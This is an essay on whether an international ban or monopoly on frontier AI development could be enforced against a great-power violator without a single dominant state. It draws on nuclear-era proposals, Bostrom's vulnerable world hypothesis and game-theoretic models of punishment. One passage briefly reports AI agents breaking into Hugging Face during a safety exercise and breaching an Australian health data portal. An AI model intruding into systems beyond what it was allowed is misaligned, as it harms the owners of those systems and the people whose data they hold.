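# Whether an AI development monopoly can be enforced without a single hegemon

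## What an AI development monopoly is and who would have to enforce it

An AI development monopoly is a worldwide arrangement under which only one authorised body, or nobody at all, may develop AI beyond an agreed limit. Supporters would set the limit near frontier AI, meaning the most capable general systems of the day and the work of building stronger ones. Most uses of existing AI would continue. No such arrangement exists, though researchers have drafted versions. Every draft needs someone to enforce the limit against a state that decides to break it. This difficulty is more political than technical, and the states most able to break the limit are also the hardest to punish.

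### Why the rule would have to be worldwide

The proposals are motivated by fear of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that developers are not on course to learn how to control ASI before they build it, and that uncontrolled ASI would plausibly lead to human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long held this view. Many researchers are less pessimistic. In a 2023 survey that the MIRI team cites, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome once AI can outperform humans at every task, but most did not. The team replies that even a 10% chance would be far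 more than governments tolerate from nuclear power or any comparable industry. It adds that a halt would also help with misuse, mass unemployment and instability between states, so people who doubt the extinction argument might still want one.

The harm from a badly run chemical plant falls mostly on the surrounding town and the country that licensed the plant. A superintelligent system that escaped human control would not stay in the country that built it. A state that forbids such development at home therefore gives up the benefits but keeps most of the danger, because someone else can still build the system. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A joint pause by the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. The team concedes that nobody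 knows how far today's most advanced systems are from superintelligence, but a ban at home would still leave a state exposed even if these estimates were well off.

Companies face the same problem. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would go on without him. Any developer can reason this way, and if they all do, the race continues even when all of them would prefer it to stop.

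A development monopoly could take one of two forms. Under a joint project, governments pool frontier work in a single authorised body and forbid it everywhere else. Under a ban, they forbid it to everyone, either for a period or until some safety test is met. The MIRI draft proposes a ban. It rejects the joint project, arguing that an international body would know no better than a company how to make a superintelligence safe.

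The choice between a joint project and a ban also affects enforcement, though neither is clearly easier to enforce. A state that leaves a joint project could lose access to the most advanced systems, which gives members a reason to stay. The project would also be ahead of any defector, at least at first. But a departing member might take home the staff it trained and the knowledge it accumulated there. A ban creates no such pool of expertise, but it also creates no lead, so a violator who goes slightly past the limit is immediately ahead of everyone else.

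### Agreeing, detecting, judging, punishing

Enforcing an AI agreement involves at least four jobs, and a regime can do some of them well and fail at the rest.

Suppose governments have outlawed training runs above a certain size, and one of them starts such a run in an undeclared data centre. The states must already have agreed on the rule, including where the limit lies and who may change it. Someone then has to detect the run by inspecting sites, tracking chips, watching power consumption or listening to informants. Someone with some authority has to decide that the run breaks the rule, very likely while the accused government says it is doing something else. And someone has to punish the government or stop the run, by cutting off trade or chips, by sabotage, or in the last resort by force.

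Detection has a large technical literature, and much of the MIRI draft deals with it. Whether an agreement needs a dominant enforcer depends mainly on how violations are judged and punished. This is clearest if we assume that detection has already succeeded and the other governments know what the violator is doing. The assumption is generous, because in practice the evidence would be incomplete, and a government that did not want to bear the economic cost of sanctions could always ask for more. But better inspection will not save the agreement if states would fail to act even on a breach they all acknowledge, so detection becomes the main concern only if they would act.

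Judging is listed separately because the enforcers can know of a breach without declaring one. A declaration may oblige them to impose penalties, and they may never make it if the accused or its allies sit on the body that decides.

Punishment for a forbidden AI project also has to take effect within the breakout time, which is how long a violator needs, once it starts cheating, to obtain what the agreement forbids. A later penalty may hurt the violator without protecting anyone. By contrast, a trade agreement can tolerate a penalty that works only after three years, because the injured party can recover its losses afterwards.

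### From one enforcer to many

Writers on international order use several terms for the party that judges and punishes. These terms can be roughly ordered by how many independent decisions enforcement requires.

World government, at one end, is a political authority above the existing states that can make law for them and compel obedience. States under it would no longer be sovereign in the matters it controls. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's broader term "singleton" means a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which need not be a state. A world government strong enough to have no rival would be a singleton, but so would any other body that could settle the world's largest questions without a competitor. In either case, a single decision is enough to start enforcement.

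A hegemon is one state strong enough to make and enforce rules for the others, though they remain formally independent. Here, too, a single government decides, but the other states keep their own armies, economies and foreign policies. The hegemon therefore has to stay stronger than they are and remain willing to pay for enforcing the rule. If the hegemon itself builds the forbidden system, there is by definition no equally strong state to stop it.

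An alliance is a limited set of states that promise to act together, usually against a threat from outside the group. Several governments have to decide whether to act, but they have chosen one another and tend to share an adversary. Collective security is more ambitious because all members of a group promise to act together against any member that breaks the peace. Allies know roughly whom they may have to fight, while a member of a collective security system might have to act against its main trading partner or its protector.

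Sharing enforcement among more governments spreads the burden and reduces the danger of giving one government power over all the rest, but it also increases the number of governments that can hesitate to act. Real arrangements often mix the types. For example, a body may have nearly universal membership on paper while two or three members do the enforcing.

### Why the hard case is a great power

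Nearly any point on this scale would be enough against a small state. A country with no chip industry depends on foreign suppliers for compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems), and larger states can cut off that supply with little harm to themselves. Scher and colleagues expect that a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring other potential developers into an agreement, or suppress their projects enough to remove the threat. That seems plausible, but it assumes that both leaders take part, and it leaves open what happens if one of them violates the agreement.

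A great-power defector is a state that breaks the agreement and is strong enough that punishing it would seriously harm those who tried. Today that mainly means the United States or China. Both have nuclear weapons, which limit the force others can use against them, and both can hurt those who impose economic penalties.

A dispute in November 2026 gave a small example of the second point. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, in part to stop Chinese organisations from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such rentals would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7%. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings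 between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. It could have let its suspended export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and military equipment, come back into force, but on 24 November it extended the suspension.

The episode shows most of the problems an enforcer would face, although nobody was punishing a treaty violation and governments might accept much greater losses if they thought their survival was at stake. The pressure covered only part of the target's supply, the target could retaliate, and the target was working to need the supply less. President Trump made the last point when he said that China "makes chips too" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). If the United States were the violator, the others would have to act against the government that now writes those export rules.

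### Where governments and laboratories stand

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other, but not to limit its development. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping decided to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described its purpose at the time as a "protocol", in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held a first conversation in September, alongside trade talks. After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"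 dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would have to tell each other.

The channel addresses a fairly specific worry about accidents and misunderstandings. In July, autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Had agents like these entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have had an obvious way to assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. A hotline may help with that, but it doesn't provide a way to judge or punish a state that builds a forbidden system on purpose.

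The two governments describe the dialogue in similar words but want different things from it. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred name for the technology, and Beijing calls it the China–US AI Dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, presented the dialogue as a step towards a global system centred on the United Nations.

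The proposal closest to enforcement on either side's agenda appeared in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television. It proposed that the November round work on a shared grading of AI risks and on rules for reporting incidents, including the consequences if a side fails to report. Any penalty would apply to unreported incidents rather than to AI development itself.

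Outside experts expect little more than this. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, VOA reported. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, noted that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

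When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they set no limit on what AI either country may build. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, but no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed. Trump also announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. The two countries' AI dialogue was a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as due that month.

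The guardrails fit poorly with the rest of American policy. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, and Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead. Some of the pressure for restraint comes from inside the industry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that researchers would have to leave the "default path" for humanity to keep control of superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted his essay and demanded that Congress pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence outright.

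## The argument that only a world government or a singleton can stop a dangerous technology

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI without limiting its development. On one view nobody should expect more from them, because states with no authority above them will not reliably give up a dangerous technology. Writers made this argument about the atomic bomb long before anyone applied it to AI. It has four premises:

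1. Some technologies reward the state that cheats. All states would be safer if none of them went ahead, but each has a strong reason to do so, either for gain or because it fears that the others will.
2. Independent states often fail to solve problems of this kind, which social scientists call collective action problems.
3. If the technology is destructive enough, even one failure is catastrophic.
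4. Only an agency above the states can rule failure out.

The conclusion is that safety requires such an agency, whether a world government or some other singleton.

The argument is strongest where the danger is permanent, because small risks accumulate. If restraint has a 1% chance of breaking down each year, it has about a 61% chance of lasting fifty years (0.99^50) and about a 37% chance of lasting a century.

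### Russell and Einstein after Hiroshima

Three days after the destruction of Hiroshima, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell was writing an article that set out an early design for a development monopoly run by a joint international body. McMaster University's *The Atomic Bomb* (2019) reproduces the article from his manuscript. Russell wrote that either war or civilisation had to end, and that ending war would take an international authority with the sole power to make atomic bombs. The authority would control all uranium, guard it with its own armed forces, and take over every existing bomb and bomb factory. Russell thought that nobody could resist it and that it would face brief revolts at worst.

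He then called the plan Utopian, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would pool its weapons. He thought it less Utopian, but less desirable, for the Americans to use their temporary lead to disarm every country that would not enter a close military alliance with them. This might take one or two short wars. Russell did not expect it to happen, because he believed respect for international justice would hold Washington back. His remaining hope was that one power would come out of the next world war strong enough to establish a "peaceful hegemony". So even in August 1945, Russell distinguished a world authority from a hegemon and preferred the former.

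The American route troubled Russell. In September 1945 he wrote to a correspondent that preventive war was the only way to save the world but that he would never advocate it, according to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre. His later statements are harder to classify. Perkins (1994) distinguishes an unconditional call for war from one that depends on how the Soviet Union behaves. Russell wanted the Soviet Union to agree to world government, to international control of atomic energy, or to both. In December 1947 he told an audience in London that another world war with atomic bombs would probably end all life, according to N.Z.P.A.'s *Single World Authority Only Possible Means of Preventing Atomic War*.

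Albert Einstein started from the more general claim that war is inevitable as long as sovereign nations have great power, and that the bomb had only made it more destructive. He published this view in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1945, in an article that the journalist Raymond Swing ghost-wrote, according to Time's *Einstein on Politics*. In *Control of Atomic Bomb*, a newspaper reprint of the article, Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain found a world government and commit all their military strength to it. The Soviet Union would write the first draft of the constitution, to ease its distrust. Smaller countries could join or stay out. Einstein admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but less than he feared another war. If states did not create one by agreement, he expected it to arrive in a more dangerous form, when a war left one power dominating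 all the others.

Einstein also wanted to entrust the secret of the bomb to this government. In the same month, the American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr (1945) pointed out in *The Atomic Issue* that the scientific principles had been common knowledge for decades and that only a fraction of the procedure was secret. This objection applies less to Russell's plan, which depends on controlling uranium. Current proposals to limit AI by tracking chips rest on similar reasoning, since most of the relevant science is public.

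After the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American plan for international control of atomic energy, Einstein (1947) proposed in *Atomic War or Peace* to invite the Russians into a world government and to go ahead without them if they refused. He saw "great peril" in this and tried to reduce it. The new body would keep no military secrets, admit Russian observers to every session, and impose no penalty on a country that stayed out. Its members would pool their armies and mix the units, so that soldiers did not serve only in their own regions. Members could not secede, which he admitted might lead to civil war.

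Until the Soviet Union joined, however, Einstein's world government would have been a large alliance with no authority over the state most likely to build the bomb next. He was counting on the Soviet leaders to change their minds once they saw it working. Founding a world government is also a harder collective action problem than banning a single weapon, because states would have to give up their armies. If governments distrust each other too much to agree on the ban, it is hard to see why they would agree on a world government. Russell thought they probably wouldn't, which is why he ended up considering conquest.

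### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom later extended the argument to technology in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

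The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States cannot watch their own people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a grave crime. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake. Motives also vary widely. Many people and governments pursue money, power or status, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

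Some of Bostrom's cases concern individuals, such as one in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The case relevant to a great-power defector is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a reasonably secure ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that a single explosion had disabled other weapons over a much wider radius, and that nobody could have detected a launch in time to respond. Whichever side struck first would then have suffered fairly little damage while the other side was destroyed. Both governments would have known this, so even a government that didn't want war might have attacked out of fear.

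Bostrom classes this as a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and, under semi-anarchic conditions, have incentives to do so. The harm need not be intentional or certain. In another of his examples, Manhattan Project scientists calculate a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and they would need ten more years to find out whether it will. They might well have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. He adds in a note that a leading developer in a race to build superintelligence could face a similar choice between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

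He writes that with effective global governance, the solution to a Type-2a vulnerability becomes "trivial", because the governing institution can forbid every state to use the technology destructively. It could order states to dismantle all their nuclear weapons, for example, and then inspect as intrusively as necessary. Or it could keep its own nuclear arsenal as protection against any state that tried to rebuild.

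The solution is trivial largely because Bostrom defines governance as the capacity to reliably secure cooperation between states even when they have very strong incentives to defect. An institution with that capacity can enforce a ban more or less by definition, and the difficulty lies in creating it. Bostrom says openly that he will discuss the difficulties only briefly and the possible downsides hardly at all.

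He also leaves open who should have this capacity. On his argument, it would in theory suffice to have either one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution on everybody else in a dire emergency or powerful multilateral institutions. He does not conclude that the world should build either of them. He offers the hypothesis as one additional reason for stronger global governance, but does not judge whether the reasons in favour outweigh those against, which include the chance that a pernicious ideology permanently captures a world government.

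### Whether any technology is that dangerous

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that the world is becoming as vulnerable as Bostrom's examples suggest. In "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage over time with bombs, germs or computer hacking. He later added a comment by Anders Sandberg, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, who had found that the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar.

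This reply addresses the cases about individuals but not "safe first strike", because large states already have the means of mass destruction and the only question is whether they have reason to use them. Hanson's more general worry does apply to states. Lawyers warn that extreme cases make bad law, and he suspects that basing policy on very unlikely disasters causes the same problem. One can also imagine extreme scenarios that count against stronger governance, and weighing the two sets against each other may be very hard.

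A good record so far is weak evidence that no black ball exists. To illustrate why, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each thinly coated with oxide. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the inhabitants would find the idea implausible until they had learned a good deal of chemistry. After that, any of them could set the sands alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis and treats the choice between them as open. Bostrom also calls his own hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

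In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, proposes that researchers map possible technologies in advance, so that they know roughly where the dangerous ones lie. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's remedies. Such a map would show governments what to restrict, but a government that wanted the dangerous technology could use the same map to find it.

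With AI, the incentive to cheat depends heavily on what governments believe. A government that was certain a forbidden system would kill everyone would have no reason to build it. It would be tempted if it thought the risk was small, trusted its own engineers to control what others could not, or expected a rival to build the system regardless. AI researchers disagree widely about the risk, so some government will probably hold one of these beliefs, which makes the first premise plausible for AI. But strong shared evidence of danger could weaken the incentive without any new authority. Bostrom allows something similar for "safe first strike", which would be much less alarming between states that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. With only a few actors, a change of outlook in one or two of them could matter a lot.

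### The Cold War as a test

Einstein expected war unless states quickly formed a world government. They never formed one, but the war he expected did not happen. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, even though the United States and the Soviet Union confronted each other for four decades.

Bostrom replies that the Cold War superpowers lived with the nuclear danger without removing it. Both sides accepted that the threat was real. Getting rid of most nuclear weapons would have reduced it substantially and might have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. How close the world came to nuclear war is still disputed. Bostrom cites an estimate based on near misses that put the chance of avoiding it below 50%, but also cites the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think the risk was very low throughout. The fact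 that no nuclear war occurred doesn't settle the dispute, because even with a 2% risk each year, the chance of getting through 45 years would have been about 40%.

The Cold War is also a better precedent for not using a weapon than for not building one. Deterrence discouraged each superpower from attacking, but it depended on both having nuclear weapons, and their combined arsenals reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. A development monopoly requires states not to build the technology at all. On that narrower question, the superpowers' own arms buildup supports the pessimists.

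States do better on some other problems. Bostrom counts the Montreal Protocol, under which they phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a success. But he worries that an agreement could come too late. Holdouts and domestic opposition can delay one for decades, while safeguards could be needed very soon after a danger becomes obvious, or even while people can still deny it.

Frequent failure still does not show that only an agency above the states could work, because every arrangement can fail. Einstein's world government might have collapsed into civil war, and a singleton of any kind could itself misuse the technology it guards. It is fairer to compare levels of risk. In the example with a 1% annual chance of breakdown, reducing that chance to 0.1% would raise the likelihood of lasting a century from 37% to about 90%. A temporary ban could tolerate more risk. Even at 1% a year,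 it would have about an 82% chance of lasting twenty years, which might be enough if researchers learned in that time how to make stronger systems safe. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the argument is much weaker if some risk of failure is acceptable.

In the "safe first strike" scenario, the violation is itself the catastrophe. But a government that starts a forbidden training run has not yet built a superintelligence, and others have the rest of the breakout time to stop it. An AI agreement could therefore survive several violations if its members noticed each one and acted quickly, but it might not survive even one that they discovered late.

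### Mutual restraint as a third option

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that there is an alternative to both independent states and a ruler above them. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he describes three kinds of political order. Under anarchy nobody restrains the members, and under hierarchy a superior does. Under the third, which he calls negarchy, the members restrain one another through institutions that also prevent any of them from dominating the rest. Deudney agrees with the early advocates of world government that nuclear weapons make unrestrained anarchy too dangerous. But he also considers a world state with a monopoly of force dangerous, so he favors arms control in which states bind one another.

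His main historical example is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The states gave up separate foreign policies but kept their own militias, and the federal government had only a small standing army. Power was divided so that neither the centre nor any single state could easily dominate. The example shows that political units can accept real limits without submitting to an ordinary central state. It also shows a problem with enforcement, because the union had no agreed way to deal with a large group of members that wanted to leave, and it settled the matter by civil war.

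The American states also had a common language and no nuclear weapons, so the United States and China would probably find mutual restraint harder. Still, Deudney's third option weakens the claim that only an agency above the states can provide security. Mutual restraint may or may not be reliable enough when one of the strongest members breaks the rules.

### Needing a singleton and needing a hegemon

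Deudney and Bostrom are closer than they first appear, because Bostrom uses "singleton" very broadly. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) requires a single agency at the top that can prevent threats to its existence and supremacy and can control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code could be a singleton.

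Bostrom imagines a code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents follow it, and as long as they can monitor and enforce compliance, others may find it in their interest to adopt it too. Eventually everyone might follow it. If the code is also detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton, even though it has no capital or ruler.

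An AI agreement could work in a similar way. Its members might share chips and the benefits of permitted AI, and deny them to any state that refused the limits or inspections. If the benefits were large enough and the inspections worked, each state would do better by joining and staying in. Bostrom calls the ability to solve global coordination problems the essential property of every singleton, and a regime like this would have that ability, at least for AI.

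It is less clear whether an AI agreement would fully meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, since it would not set taxes or borders and its members could still disagree about everything else. But in the 2019 paper, Bostrom writes that the institutions need to handle only problems where failure would devastate civilisation, and need not make states cooperate on many other issues. So a successful collective regime with authority over frontier AI alone could satisfy his argument, whether or not it counts as a singleton.

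If every arrangement that reliably solves the problem counts as a singleton, the claim that only a singleton can reliably solve it is close to true by definition. In this broad sense, the claim doesn't identify which institutions would work, and accepting it is not yet a reason to want a world government. If "singleton" instead means a government above the states, the claim is substantive but open to Deudney's objection.

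Even if only a singleton could stop a dangerous technology, the world would not necessarily need a hegemon, because a singleton could be a world republic or a self-enforcing code, and neither contains a hegemon. A hegemon can also fall well short of being a singleton. In 1945 the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, and Russell believed that it could disarm the rest of the world. It did not try, and four years later the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. A leading state today might discipline most countries and still be unable to compel a nuclear-armed rival. To be a singleton, a hegemon would need the power to impose its will on the whole world by itself. Bostrom remarks that if a hegemon had that power, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably already exist.

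The claim that a singleton is necessary supports the need for a hegemon only if a group of states cannot reliably enforce a rule unless one of them dominates the rest. Bostrom does not argue for this premise. An argument for it would have to begin with enforcement, because the moral code he describes spreads only if its followers can enforce it. In an AI agreement, enforcement would mean that each member cut off a violator, even when the violator was its largest customer and other members might do so instead.

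## Why states leave the punishment of treaty violators to others

Suppose eleven states have agreed to limit AI development, and ten of them learn that the eleventh is training a forbidden system. All ten want the training to stop. Each also knows that cutting off trade with the violator would deprive its own exporters of a customer, might bring retaliation, and in the worst case could lead to war. If one of them acts and the violator gives in, the other nine become just as safe without losing trade or risking retaliation.

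Deterrence is a public good, the economists' term for a benefit that nobody can withhold from those who did not help to produce it. A government that sees a violator punished is less likely to cheat later, and every member gains from its restraint, whoever imposed the penalty. Each member therefore weighs the whole burden of punishing against only its own share of the benefit, which it may receive even if it leaves the punishment to others.

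A state can keep a treaty itself but leave the punishment of violators to others. The political scientist Alexander Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, calls this the sanctioners' dilemma. A more general name is second-order free riding. Such a state is harder to blame than a violator because it has broken no promise unless the treaty obliges members to punish.

In *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* (2006), the law professor Tseming Yang writes that the vast majority of treaty violations go unanswered, even though injured states have legal ways to respond. They may suspend aid, stop complying with the treaty themselves, or take steps that would otherwise be illegal, such as freezing the violator's assets. But where a treaty protects something everyone shares, answering one breach with another adds to the damage. For example, a government that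 responded to a forbidden training run by starting its own would create a second danger. Expulsion doesn't help much, since it frees the violator from its obligations. Asset freezes and similar reprisals can hurt the violator, but Yang notes that in practice only powerful states can use them effectively, because the target may retaliate.

### The volunteer's dilemma

A simple game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985 gives a rough idea of how often a group will fail to punish. In it, *n* states decide at the same time, without consulting one another, whether to punish a violator. One punisher is enough for deterrence, which is worth *b* to each state. A state that punishes loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*, so it ends up with *b* − *c*. A state that waits gets *b* if another state punishes and nothing otherwise.

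The game has an equilibrium for each state in which that state always punishes and the rest always wait. The difficulty is knowing which state it should be. If nothing distinguishes them, the natural solution is the symmetric one, in which every state punishes with the same probability *p*. For a state to leave its choice to chance, punishing and waiting must be equally good:

*b* − *c* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1)]

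The bracket on the right is the chance that at least one of the other states acts. Rearranging gives (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, so each state waits with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The chance that all *n* wait is therefore (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

| Cost as a share of benefit (*c*/*b*) | Nobody acts, 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | Very many states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 6% | 8% | 10% |
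| 0.5 | 25% | 42% | 46% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 88% | 89% | 90% |

Adding possible punishers makes punishment less likely, because each state relies more on the others. If a state's loss from punishing (*c*) is half its gain from deterrence (*b*), each of two states punishes half the time, but each of ten does so only about 7% of the time. The chance that nobody punishes never rises above *c*/*b*, however, so the loss from punishing usually matters more than the number of states. The ratio might be 0.1 for punishing a small country that imports all its chips. It might be 0.9 for a nuclear-armed power that can retaliate, and then even two enforcers would usually both hold back. If the loss exceeds the gain, nobody punishes.

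If a government believed a forbidden project could kill everyone, it would set *b* very high, which would lower the ratio even when the violator was a great power. Governments that doubted the danger would see mostly the cost of punishment.

The model leaves out several features of real enforcement. Governments talk to each other and can agree on who acts. They can also wait to see what others do, which is dangerous if the violator's breakout time is short. The violator can threaten some enforcers and offer trade to others. Most importantly, one punisher is rarely enough against a great power. If one country stops selling it chips while another continues, the first loses the business and the violator loses little. Each supplier then has reason to wait for the others, and a group may omit its most painful measure, as the League of Nations did when it left oil out of its sanctions on Italy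 in 1935.

States also differ in how much they lose by punishing violators, and this can help. Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, ran a laboratory version with 252 students in Zurich. In each round, one player could take 50 units from each of two or five others. Any victim could pay 25 units to recover everyone's money, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.5 for the victim who paid. Each victim paid 47% of the time in groups of two victims and 24% in groups of five, compared with the model's predictions of 50% and 16%. Victims in the larger groups acted more often than predicted, so thefts went unanswered no more often than in the smaller groups.

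In another version, one victim could still punish the thief for 25, but the others had to pay 35. The players could not discuss who should punish, yet most soon left it to the one with the lower cost. In the last five rounds, that player punished 90% of thefts in the small groups and 84% in the large ones. These groups also punished more thefts overall than groups in which everyone had the same cost, even though the other members' costs were higher.

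If states can see that punishing a violator would burden one of them less than the others, that can settle who acts. In world politics, that state would often be the strongest, which doesn't help if the strongest state is the violator.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

Another way to make states act is to penalise those that do not. In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod called this kind of rule a metanorm and tested it in a computer simulation. According to *Axelrod's metanorms models*, each of the 20 players had levels of boldness and vengefulness that determined its behaviour. Each trait had eight possible levels, making 64 strategies. The most successful players tended to leave more offspring.

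A player who broke the rule gained 3 points and took 1 from every other player. A player who punished a violator lost 2 points, and the violator lost 9. Players who never punished kept their 2 points and still benefited when others enforced the rule, so in the long run the willingness to punish tended to die out and violations spread. Axelrod then allowed players to punish anyone who saw a violation and ignored it. Players who ignored a violation still kept their 2 points but now risked losing 9, and the rule survived.

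Someone still has to punish the players who did not punish violators, and doing so also lowers the punisher's own payoff. A sensible player would leave it to others, so the metanorm seems to need another metanorm to enforce it, and so on without end. Axelrod avoided this regress by assuming that a single trait, vengefulness, governed both kinds of punishment, so a player who punished violators could not choose to spare those who didn't. Governments can easily separate the two. A state may be willing to sanction a rival that builds forbidden AI but unwilling to sanction an ally that keeps trading with that rival.

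The results are also fragile. Galán and Izquierdo (2005) rebuilt the simulation in *Appearances can be deceiving* and could get the opposite results by running it longer, changing some parameters slightly, or replacing arbitrary assumptions.

Something like a metanorm exists between states. The United States uses secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with a country that it has sanctioned. They work because few companies can do without access to the American market and the dollar. Members of an AI agreement could adopt a similar rule, under which any state that went on supplying chips to a violator would lose its own supply. This might well work against a small supplier. But if the state that refused to punish the violator were a great power, the others would face the same problem again, with two powerful targets.

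### Costly punishment in the laboratory

Many people in experiments pay to punish strangers without getting anything back, unlike the calculating players in these models. The usual experiment is the public goods game, in which players choose how much of their money to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally. The group earns most if everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by giving nothing. Some versions let players pay to reduce one another's earnings.

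*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments of this kind. The researchers varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20 players), the number of rounds (1 to 30) and the cost of punishing. They tested 360 combinations with 7,100 participants, comparing games that allowed punishment with otherwise identical games that did not.

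In the first wave of 320 combinations, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it also used up both the punishers' and their targets' money, and average earnings fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everybody contributes fully. In a second wave of 40 new combinations, with several groups in each, earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and that fall could be due to chance.

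Outcomes varied widely around the averages. In the first wave, punishment cut earnings by 44% in some settings and raised them by 43% in others. Whether players could talk predicted the effect of punishment better than any other feature. States can talk, so in that respect their position is closer to the games with a chat window than to those without one.

It is also harder to predict who will punish than the theory suggests. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) compared cooperators, who tend to contribute when others do, with free riders, who tend to contribute nothing. Among those who met someone less generous than themselves, 57% of the free riders punished, compared with 44% of the cooperators. The comparison included only 46 people, so the difference means little, but free riders clearly did not avoid the cost of punishing. In *Punitive preferences, monetary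 incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (2015), Diekmann and Przepiorka found that some people punished even when they could not profit from it, though punishment was more common when they could.

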